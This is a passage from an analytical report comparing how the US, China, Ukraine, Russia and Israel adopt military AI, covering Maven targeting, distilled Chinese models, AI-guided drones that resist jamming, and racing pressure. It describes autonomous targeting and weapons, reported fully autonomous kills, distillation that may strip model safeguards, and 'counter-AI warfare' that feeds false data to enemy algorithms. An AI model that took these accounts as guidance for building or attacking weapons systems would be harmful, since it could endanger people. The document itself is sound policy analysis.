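Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find new tactics. Agent Network develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and run battles. These agents are programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Two other projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant aims to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", though it is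 unclear what that means in practice. The last two put AI into office work. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents builds agents for administrative tasks. Each project leader reports progress every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by intended users.

Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow" the seven. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks all of them by speed and impact. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, this forced copying addresses the Pentagon's usual weakness, which is in spreading new technology rather than inventing it.

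Other rules target common causes of delay. New commercial models should reach staff within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI are subject to a funding review. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

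Pentagon offices do not always carry out orders like these. Hegseth gave them 30 days to hand over data catalogues that a May 2021 memorandum had already required. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers enforcement the hardest problem. It also warns that wider data sharing will give spies more to steal, and that the 30-day rule could make the military dependent on a few AI companies.

At least one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, has already reached many users. But officials describe the United States' starting position differently. Hegseth wrote of building on an American lead in military AI, while Annett and Giordano report that his research chief, Emil Michael, has stressed that the department historically deployed too little of it. Both could be right if rivals had deployed even less.

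### How the Maven Smart System works

The software company Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, the part of Project Maven that staff see on their screens. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives one of the fullest public accounts of the system. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Sensors used incompatible data formats, so analysts had to consult several systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

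Maven puts the data on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks that each one is labeled correctly. A user can then select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, sends the order and watches the result in the same system. Staff used to need eight or nine systems to do all this.

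Staff use language models to analyze what the vision models have found. They can ask questions in ordinary English, request possible courses of action, and search for patterns across thousands of detections. The language models also help with paperwork, such as checking whether policy allows the United States to share a piece of intelligence with an ally. Some of this account comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which show the software at its best.

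Claude was the only language model in Maven until 2026, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it during a contract dispute with Anthropic. Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said that connecting other models to classified networks took a lot of work. That casts some doubt on the 30-day target, at least for the networks where the military plans its operations.

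#### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, did much to turn Maven into a working tool. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how it did this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, assigning them to units and, in the final stage, firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and quickly learned from the exercises whether each new version helped. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. At least 21 companies took part, and the main contractor could add or drop them as the work went on.

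A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. This is the best evidence that the software changed how a unit is organized as well as how fast it works, but it comes from exercises, and Probasco relied heavily on interviews with people who had built or used the system. Army leaders hope to eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

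Probasco gives much of the credit to a few officers. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work in the corps, understood artillery, AI and government contracts. General Erik Kurilla judged the project by how well it improved targeting, which left the team free to change its plans, and he kept championing it when he took over Central Command. Moffett and Reeves played similar roles in the interwar US Navy. But a method that spreads when one general moves to a new command may not reach units whose generals are less interested.

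#### How far Maven has spread

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months, which led CSIS to estimate about 80,000 in 2026. That is under 3 percent of the Pentagon's three million staff, but most of those staff never choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

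Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven through a single classified network in August 2025. About a year later, some 5,500 Marines were using it in a month, and a Maven application had replaced the manual process for filing situation reports. Since October 2026, every command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts on any network it has permission to use. The Corps has encouraged commands to name someone to lead the work but said its implementation plan would come later.

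### Processing targets and striking them

The evidence that Maven's capacity rose from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 is thin. Steckler and CSIS both report the increase, but both rely on an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so neither confirms the other. CSIS says the official spoke anonymously to Katrina Manson for a book about Maven.

Officials have given clearer figures for strikes in the Iran war. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill puts the total at more than 2,000 after 96 hours, and Steckler puts it at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

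Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 that staff could reportedly process a day. The comparison is rough, because staff reject some of the targets they process, and 5,000 may be a peak rather than an average. But it suggests that finding targets was not the main limit on the campaign. Aircraft, munitions such as the Tomahawks that US forces used up, and the number of targets worth hitting probably mattered more.

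CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Maven may not account for all of that increase, because planners had years to list fixed sites in Iran before the war began.

Steckler doubts that faster targeting has changed how America fights, and compares the numbers from Iran with the sorties and bombs that American commanders counted in Vietnam. But a disappointing war is weak evidence about adoption, since good targeting cannot make a campaign with unrealistic aims succeed. The familiar pattern of the Iran campaign supports his view better. Staff picked targets, commanders approved them, and aircraft and missiles hit them. American targeting has therefore reached the third step of adoption, changed workflows, but not the fourth, a redesigned force.

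### Eight barriers to a redesigned force

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example because they are among the hardest kinds of military AI to adopt.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army went on praising its Apache and Shadow pairing for months after announcing that it would end the programme |
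| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the purchase of the Switchblade attack drone and another managed its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that building drones in the United States without Chinese parts costs 100 times as much |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
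| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Maven avoided several of these problems. It needed no new factories, and it helped existing staff without threatening pilots or ships. The Pentagon's drone programmes have struggled more. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025, the programme had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the services for money and contracts,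 and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

Yet the same bureaucracy has also moved quickly. SpektreWorks, which makes the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, may have as few as fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its drones were flying in combat less than a year later. Copying a proven design must have helped, and it is unclear how many drones the company can make. In the first round of a later Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian design beat the best American entry by more than ten points out of 100.

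Steckler expects a total war to lower most of the barriers, but warns that this could happen too late. The United States would have to find replacements for Chinese parts, expand its factories and retrain its units while fighting. He would keep some barriers, including testing, in a modernized form, but the Pentagon has already cut its testing staff.

Careers are another sign of how far off the fourth step is. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, imagines a US Air Force career field for AI engineers, who would join ordinary units, watch people work and automate the tedious parts. For example, if four fighters are protecting a valuable aircraft and their refuelling tanker moves without warning, someone has to work out when two of them can leave to refuel so that the other two have enough fuel to wait. The calculation is simple but hard to do while flying, and a program could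 do it quickly. Sweeney also wants a senior AI leader to stay in the job for six to ten years. If Rosen is right about the importance of promotion, these personnel questions could matter more for adoption than the next AI model.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives an army engines and armour, informatization connects its forces through computers and networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. In an intelligentized war, the advantage goes to the side that decides faster, influences how its enemy thinks and shortens the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

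AI could help China carry out its existing plan to disable an enemy's network by finding the network's weak points and striking several of them before the enemy recovers. The Pentagon wants something similar from Agent Network, so the two militaries' goals are more alike than their terminology suggests.

An early theory does not guarantee success, as the Soviet Union found with precision strike. Unlike the Soviet Union, China has a strong civilian technology industry. Its policy of military-civil fusion directs universities, laboratories and companies towards military needs and tries to make it easier for new suppliers to win contracts. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the policy tries to strengthen the link between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that this system is built to spread technology, and that the Pentagon's seven projects try to achieve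 the same result without central political control.

### What contracts, research papers and displays reveal

The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 of AI-related contracts awarded by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were the main suppliers, but many less traditional firms also won contracts.

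Nearly 120 contracts a month indicate a serious effort, and the newer suppliers suggest that military-civil fusion has had some effect. But a contract is evidence only of access, the first step. It does not show that the supplier delivered something useful or that soldiers use it. Judged by contracts alone, Replicator would have looked like a success when the Pentagon signed for its Switchblades. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, which may include the most important ones.

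#### Learning from American models

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report from the end of July, describes more than 80 academic papers and patents in which researchers linked to China's military used distillation to train Chinese models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

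In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military source code. They considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for software that monitors social media.

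Cheung believes that Chinese military scientists are systematically copying the reasoning steps of American models, as well as their answers, for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. This copying, called distillation, would be valuable because a small model that has learned to reason can run on equipment that could not hold the original. Anthropic warned that a copied model may lose the original's safeguards. China's government rejects American accusations about distillation and says that American companies use similar practices.

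Other papers in the review cover shrinking models for battlefield use, which does not require an American model. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could analyse video and help with navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operator. A 2026 study from the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines.

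The papers show that PLA researchers are working on practical problems, some of which the Americans also face, but not that any unit has the results. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was far behind the best models when the Unit 96941 paper appeared in 2025. This might mean that Chinese military research moves slowly, or that researchers publish only work that no longer matters much.

China also shows some signs of preparation outside the laboratory. In September 2025 it included uncrewed ground machines, some of them robotic "wolves", in a military parade in Beijing, though the parade showed only that the machines exist and can move. Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes feeding the enemy false data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking the infrastructure that stores its data. If the reports are accurate, these soldiers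 may be learning to fight American AI before they have much of their own, just as China developed missiles to attack carriers before it had many carriers itself.

### Obstacles on both sides

#### Chips and models

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, but its models are not far behind. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a popular leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. In response, Elbaum suggests that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies and arrange to use some new models before the public can.

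The chip shortage matters less for small models on drones than for language models that serve hundreds of thousands of staff. Distillation also helps more with the small models.

#### Data and combat experience

Hegseth claims in his strategy that no other military can match the United States' "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has no comparable data.

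The American data advantage is smaller than it sounds, however. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The chief technology officer of a Navy AI task force said that the Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Much of the data the United States collected over those two decades shows insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and cannot be used to train a model to recognize a Chinese destroyer. A war over Taiwan would be fought close to China, which can watch ships and aircraft there every day in peacetime.

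Militaries also learn in combat which of their ideas do not work. American drones did badly at first in Ukraine, and some companies succeeded only after they developed and tested their systems at the front. Chinese officers can study the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but they cannot test their own software in them. The American military has fought constantly by comparison, but mostly against weaker opponents. Marshall made the same complaint about its use of guided weapons.

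#### Command culture

Officers in the PLA share authority with political commissars, who represent the Communist Party. For years, Chinese military publications have criticized commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Decision-support software could appeal to leaders who distrust their officers' judgement, and it would let those leaders watch subordinates more closely. But someone still has to act on the software's recommendations, and an officer who fears blame may prefer to wait for instructions.

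Corruption makes the contract figures harder to interpret. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for bribery, one of whom had run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Bribes may have influenced some purchases more than units' needs did.

China's central control also lets it reorganize its military quickly. In April 2024 it abolished the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which had handled space and cyber operations, and divided its work among new organizations, one of which runs the military's information networks. The Pentagon would struggle to do this so quickly, since Congress and the services would all want a say. But reorganizing does not guarantee that the new organizations will work differently, as the US Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones showed.

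American officers are similarly reluctant to report bad news. The Army recognized Steckler's squadron as its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the Apache with the Shadow. He describes a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and that gives junior leaders few ways to say that something is failing.

### One kind of AI at a time

The table gives the furthest step supported by reasonable public evidence. A low entry for China can mean slow adoption or good secrecy.

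| Kind of AI | United States | China | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Routine use, with changed workflows in some units | Research on models for military networks | How many PLA staff use such models |
| Decision support | Changed workflows in targeting, tested in war | Access, judging by contracts and research | Whether PLA commands use it outside trials |
| Drone guidance | Access, with hundreds of drones from Replicator | Research, backed by the world's largest drone industry | How many drones on either side can guide themselves |
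| Autonomous weapons | Routine use in ships' air defences, newer types in development | Uncrewed machines on display and in simulations | How much the machines do without an operator |
| Cyber tools | Mostly secret | Research by a cyber-warfare unit | Almost everything about actual operations |

The United States is ahead in every row where there is enough evidence to compare actual use. Its lead in decision support resembles its earlier lead in precision strike, because the software fits existing jobs and frequent wars have given staff reasons to improve it. The popular claim might still be right about the fourth step, but there is no good evidence that either military has reached it with any of the newer kinds of AI.

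Secrecy affects the two columns differently. American officials release numbers that support their budgets, such as the $2.3 billion they requested for Maven and a related system in 2027. They say less about failures, and parts of the January strategy are in classified annexes. The American column therefore probably makes the military look somewhat better than it is. PLA researchers publish because their careers depend on it, while the units that might use their work publish very little. The Chinese column could overstate or understate real use, but understating it seems more likely, because few armed forces announce everything they have.

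China is most likely to overtake the United States in drones. Chinese companies have more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drone market and about 90 percent of America's, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. The PLA would still have to train operators, write tactics and find room for drones among its crewed aircraft and ships. If China pulls ahead, its lead will be due more to its factories than to its position as a challenger.

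## AI in militaries at war and in smaller states

In the war in Ukraine, both sides test new weapons against each other every day. A drone maker can learn in an afternoon at the front whether its aircraft can cope with an enemy's jamming, something that may take years to learn in peacetime.

War also makes failure easier to accept. A new drone that crashes may cost a few hundred dollars, but a military that keeps using a method that no longer works loses lives and territory. Ukraine therefore buys weapons quickly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes how fundraising campaigns such as United24 and Come Back Alive can meet a unit's request within days, without going through normal procurement. The Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units that use their software and update it during the fighting.

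The American drone maker Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers easily blocked in 2022. Skydio had warned about this weakness. Its staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years, and its next model, the X10D, could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

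### From a jammed signal to a new drone

The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal. The video can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Many drones therefore fail just before they reach their targets.

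The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law built a small module, the TFL-1, to take over at that point. Its founder demonstrated the technology to Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed dozens of soldiers and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone. The module can guide the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, so the pilot can hand over control before it comes within range of the jammer.

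According to RBC-Ukraine, one front-line unit bought a first batch of modules after a demonstration, although some of its members were sceptical. The first ten launches all hit, including some against targets that radio signals could not reach, and the unit ordered 30 more. Ten launches are a small sample, and a module that worked 80 percent of the time would still hit ten times in a row about once in nine tries. But at $300 each, the 30 extra modules cost only $9,000, so buying them was a cheap way to learn more.

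UNITED24 Media reports that the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front, now comes with the module as standard. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026) says that by February 2026 The Fourth Law had worked with dozens of drone makers to install its modules and had developed a version for drones that intercept Shaheds. AI guidance also spread this year from short-range FPV drones to larger fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front, according to Trench Art.

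### What the hit rates mean

The hit rates that Steckler cites for these drones come from Bondar's interviews. Interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed that drones reached their targets about 10 to 20 percent of the time without AI navigation and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it. These figures are estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees sell the technology. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent, in preliminary data from one brigade. The Fourth Law claims that its own module makes missions two to four times as successful.

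Even the lowest of these estimates would justify the module's cost. If a drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15 percent of the time, each success costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 module that raises the success rate to 75 percent would cut that to about $1,070. If the module only doubled the success rate to 30 percent, each success would still cost less, at about $2,670. Bondar found modules for $50 to $100 in early 2025.

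The software will probably hit a tank but may not destroy it, because it may miss the weak spot that a good pilot would aim for. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so they gain less from the module than beginners do. The module's greatest value may be that it requires so little training.

Pilots disagree about how well the technology works. A member of the unit that bought the TFL-1 said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. A drone pilot in another brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and that it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. A person still has to fly most of these drones to the area and choose the target. In September 2026 the news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

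#### How many drones use AI

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported growing use of AI-guided drones and suggested that jamming might be losing its effect.

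But Ukraine has another way around jamming: some drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine and Russia had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones. The cables can tangle and have become expensive, which may help AI guidance catch up. Still, the National Guard's choice shows that a military can adapt quickly without choosing AI.

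Figures for drones in general can therefore exaggerate the role of AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that number includes every kind of drone. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Ukraine has gone a long way towards redesigning its forces around drones, and has a separate branch for uncrewed systems, but it has done much less to redesign its forces around AI.

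Human control may have exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that Ukraine tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

### How Russia adapted

Some of Russia's most useful drones began outside its official arms industry. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes how civilian engineers and volunteers developed drones such as the Molniya in small workshops. After a design worked in combat, the state paid to standardize and mass-produce it. Private drone schools quickly add new models to their courses and connect pilots with engineers.

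The established contractor Kronshtadt did much worse. In 2021 it presented a plan for a large drone that would control a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS consulted could not confirm that Russia had ever used such a swarm. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

Russia may also have gone further than Ukraine in removing the pilot. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found a computer that could run AI software but none of the communications equipment an operator would need. The drones appear to choose their own targets and coordinate by recognizing markings on one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept revising it despite civilian casualties. If so, the V2U is an exception to Steckler's statement that every drone still needs a human pilot.

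CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* more cautiously describes the V2U as the closest anyone has come to "true end-to-end edge autonomy", in which a machine is given a goal and plans the whole mission itself. The two CSIS accounts are compatible, because a drone can select and attack a target on its own without planning the rest of the mission.

### Israel's target-generation systems

Israel's best-known military AI system, Gospel, processes intelligence and recommends bombing targets, which a person then reviews. Science|Business' *Militaries are still waiting for the AI revolution* (2024) describes the rate of recommendations as unprecedented.

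The main dispute is over the quality of the review. According to testimony gathered by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, the reviewer "need not spend a lot of time" on each target. The same outlets reported in 2024 on a second system, Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected militants. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said its software helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

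Both sides can agree that a person gives the final approval, but if reviewers accept most recommendations within seconds, the software is making most of the choices in practice. Records of how long reviewers took and how many targets they rejected would help show whether this is happening.

Like Maven, the Gospel is a sustaining innovation, so Horowitz's theory predicts quick adoption. But Israel's use of it fits badly with the idea that weaker forces adopt faster, because Israel was far stronger than its enemy in Gaza.

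### Three models of military AI adoption

*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, the Army War College article, compares three ways of buying and improving military AI. In the Western model, officials try to remove risk before a weapon reaches the field by requiring testing, certification and human control. A programme usually takes five to ten years and produces excellent weapons, but they are few and expensive. The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, costs over $30 million.

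Russia accepts more failures and improves its weapons in combat. The article's main example is the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. When operators complain about its range or explosive power, engineers at its maker, ZALA, respond within weeks. China aims for both sophistication and speed, relying on military-civil fusion, central technical standards and steady funding that does not depend on a war. The article treats Ukraine separately, as an emergency system that depends on a threat to the country's survival.

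The evidence for the Russian model is mixed. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, but the 77.7 percent hit rate is Russia's own claim. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The Chinese model is even more speculative, because the article infers it from exercises and published doctrine.

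The article's title also overstates the role of constraint. Kronshtadt faced the same sanctions and war as ZALA but failed. It depended on state contracts, while ZALA also sold drones to civilian customers and got constant feedback from the front. If China, which has plenty of money, can also adopt quickly, then scarcity is not necessary for fast adoption. The article accepts that rich militaries could copy the useful habits. It recommends changing how the United States measures weapons and testing them in allies' wars under controlled conditions.

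### Do drones and AI level the field?

The United States once led its rivals by a wide margin in stealth and precision weapons. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre argues that it has no such lead in drones and AI and will not be able to get one.

He argues that the United States cannot stop other countries from making cheap drones, because they need no special technology, and that it is bad at making them itself. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, little more than 1 percent of what Ukraine produces in a year. Like Horowitz, he thinks the cost of defence favours the attacker, since a Patriot missile costs $4 million and a Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or perhaps as little as $7,000.

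Scharre still expects rivals to get similar AI models so quickly that adoption will matter more than invention. He now supports this with the scholar Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart.

The war with Iran supports this less than it first appears to. Iran's costliest strikes on American aircraft destroyed a $300 million radar plane and hit five refuelling tankers, but they were made with missiles rather than drones. The United States still controlled the skies. Iran showed that a weaker country can hurt a stronger one and survive, but not that it can fight on equal terms.

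The attacker's cost advantage may also be temporary. Scharre mentions the Merops, an interceptor drone that costs around $15,000. If each interceptor stops one $35,000 Shahed, the defender spends less than the attacker. If the Shahed costs $7,000, the attacker still has the advantage, but by about two to one instead of several hundred to one.

#### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Weaker militaries also rely on parts and software that others control. China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Ukraine has its own battlefield-management system, Delta, but The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that it also works with Palantir and with a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt's company makes the Merops and the Bumblebee attack drone, according to Janes. Foreign firms may also be unable to deliver enough. When Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones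 from Shield AI, an American company, it could build only 120 a year.

Russia's experience suggests that rivals may struggle to exploit this dependence. Bondar reviewed 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that more than half came from US companies, while Chinese firms supplied less than 9 percent. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and Russia kept getting them despite sanctions. Russia also builds military applications on open-weight models, including Llama from the United States and Qwen from China, which are hard to take back once Russia has copied them.

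Computing power and military intelligence are harder to obtain. Scharre argues that total computing power will determine a country's strength in AI, and he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. Most small states have little computing power, which limits his claim that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker militaries. Ukraine's long-range drones need flight plans with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and planners sometimes draw them up using intelligence from allies.

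Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* goes further, predicting that language models will eventually run whole drone missions and that the United States and China will benefit most because they have the satellites, aircraft and other sensors to supply those models with information. This is speculative because, as Steckler notes, reasoning models on drones are still far too slow for combat. Even so, Scharre's case is stronger for short-range attacks on visible targets than for finding and striking distant ones.

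### Wartime habits in peacetime forces

The US military has adapted quickly in war before. Scharre writes that for years it spent too little on armoured vehicles to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but fielded 10,000 in about 18 months after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007. The Pentagon did not keep buying weapons that quickly, and Scharre is still urging it to give up its slow peacetime approach.

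Peacetime armies may find some Ukrainian methods easier to copy than others. They can place engineers with their units or tie contracts to performance in the field, but they cannot easily reproduce the donations people make, or the loose rules and personal risks they accept, when their country may disappear. In July 2025 Ukraine began inviting foreign manufacturers to test weapons at the front, which gives them feedback from combat without their own countries having to fight. But the Australian Army Research Centre describes other countries' learning from the war as "largely unstructured and fragmented".

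Individual skills can spread more easily than institutions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that people with links to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports appeared, so Ukraine did not start the trend. So far, human skills such as flying drones have spread, rather than knowledge of AI.

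Habits learned in one war can also be wrong for the next. Skydio's X2 drone failed in Ukraine because its requirements were based on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Short-range FPV drones suit a front line where the armies are close together, but they would be much less useful across a wide stretch of ocean.

### Threat or challenger status?

Ukraine is both weaker than Russia and in danger of losing its independence, and either could explain why it has adopted military AI so quickly. Its top commanders resisted small drones until they were losing ground, even though Ukraine had been the weaker side throughout, which suggests that the danger mattered more than the weakness. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* also attributes the country's rapid development of military AI to the pressure of its conflict with Russia.

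Russia complicates the explanation because it has also adapted quickly, even though it has more soldiers than Ukraine, chose to start the war, and could lose without the Russian state coming to an end. Fighting an enemy that keeps changing its methods may matter more than a threat to national survival. That would also explain why two decades of war against insurgents did not prepare American drones for jamming.

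Weakness still influences what a military adopts. Ukraine wants machines to replace soldiers largely because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Iran turned to drones and missiles during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, partly to avoid depending on foreign powers and expensive platforms. But neither example gives much reason to expect a challenger at peace to adopt quickly. China may feel threatened by the United States, but no enemy is shooting down its drones and forcing it to build better ones.

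## How gaps in adoption create pressure to race

A military at peace has to estimate what its rivals can do, because it can't learn this by fighting them as a military at war does. If it thinks a rival is getting ahead, it may field its own systems sooner or check them less, even if neither side wants a war.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans also had good reason to fear the British fleet, because they knew it could seize their colonies and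 trade.

Fear can also narrow the options that planners consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An AI strategy that compares only being ahead with being behind also leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back.

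The pressure to race depends on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive its rival's head start can wait. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet head start, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A dominant military should find it easier to wait, but Jervis adds that its strength may frighten others into arming.

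The dilemma is also milder when defending is easier than attacking. Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders is still an open question. Kempkey and colleagues note that cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in armoured assaults in Ukraine, which suggests an advantage for defenders. Leaders who believe attackers have the advantage could still be afraid to wait.

### Trading safety for a lead

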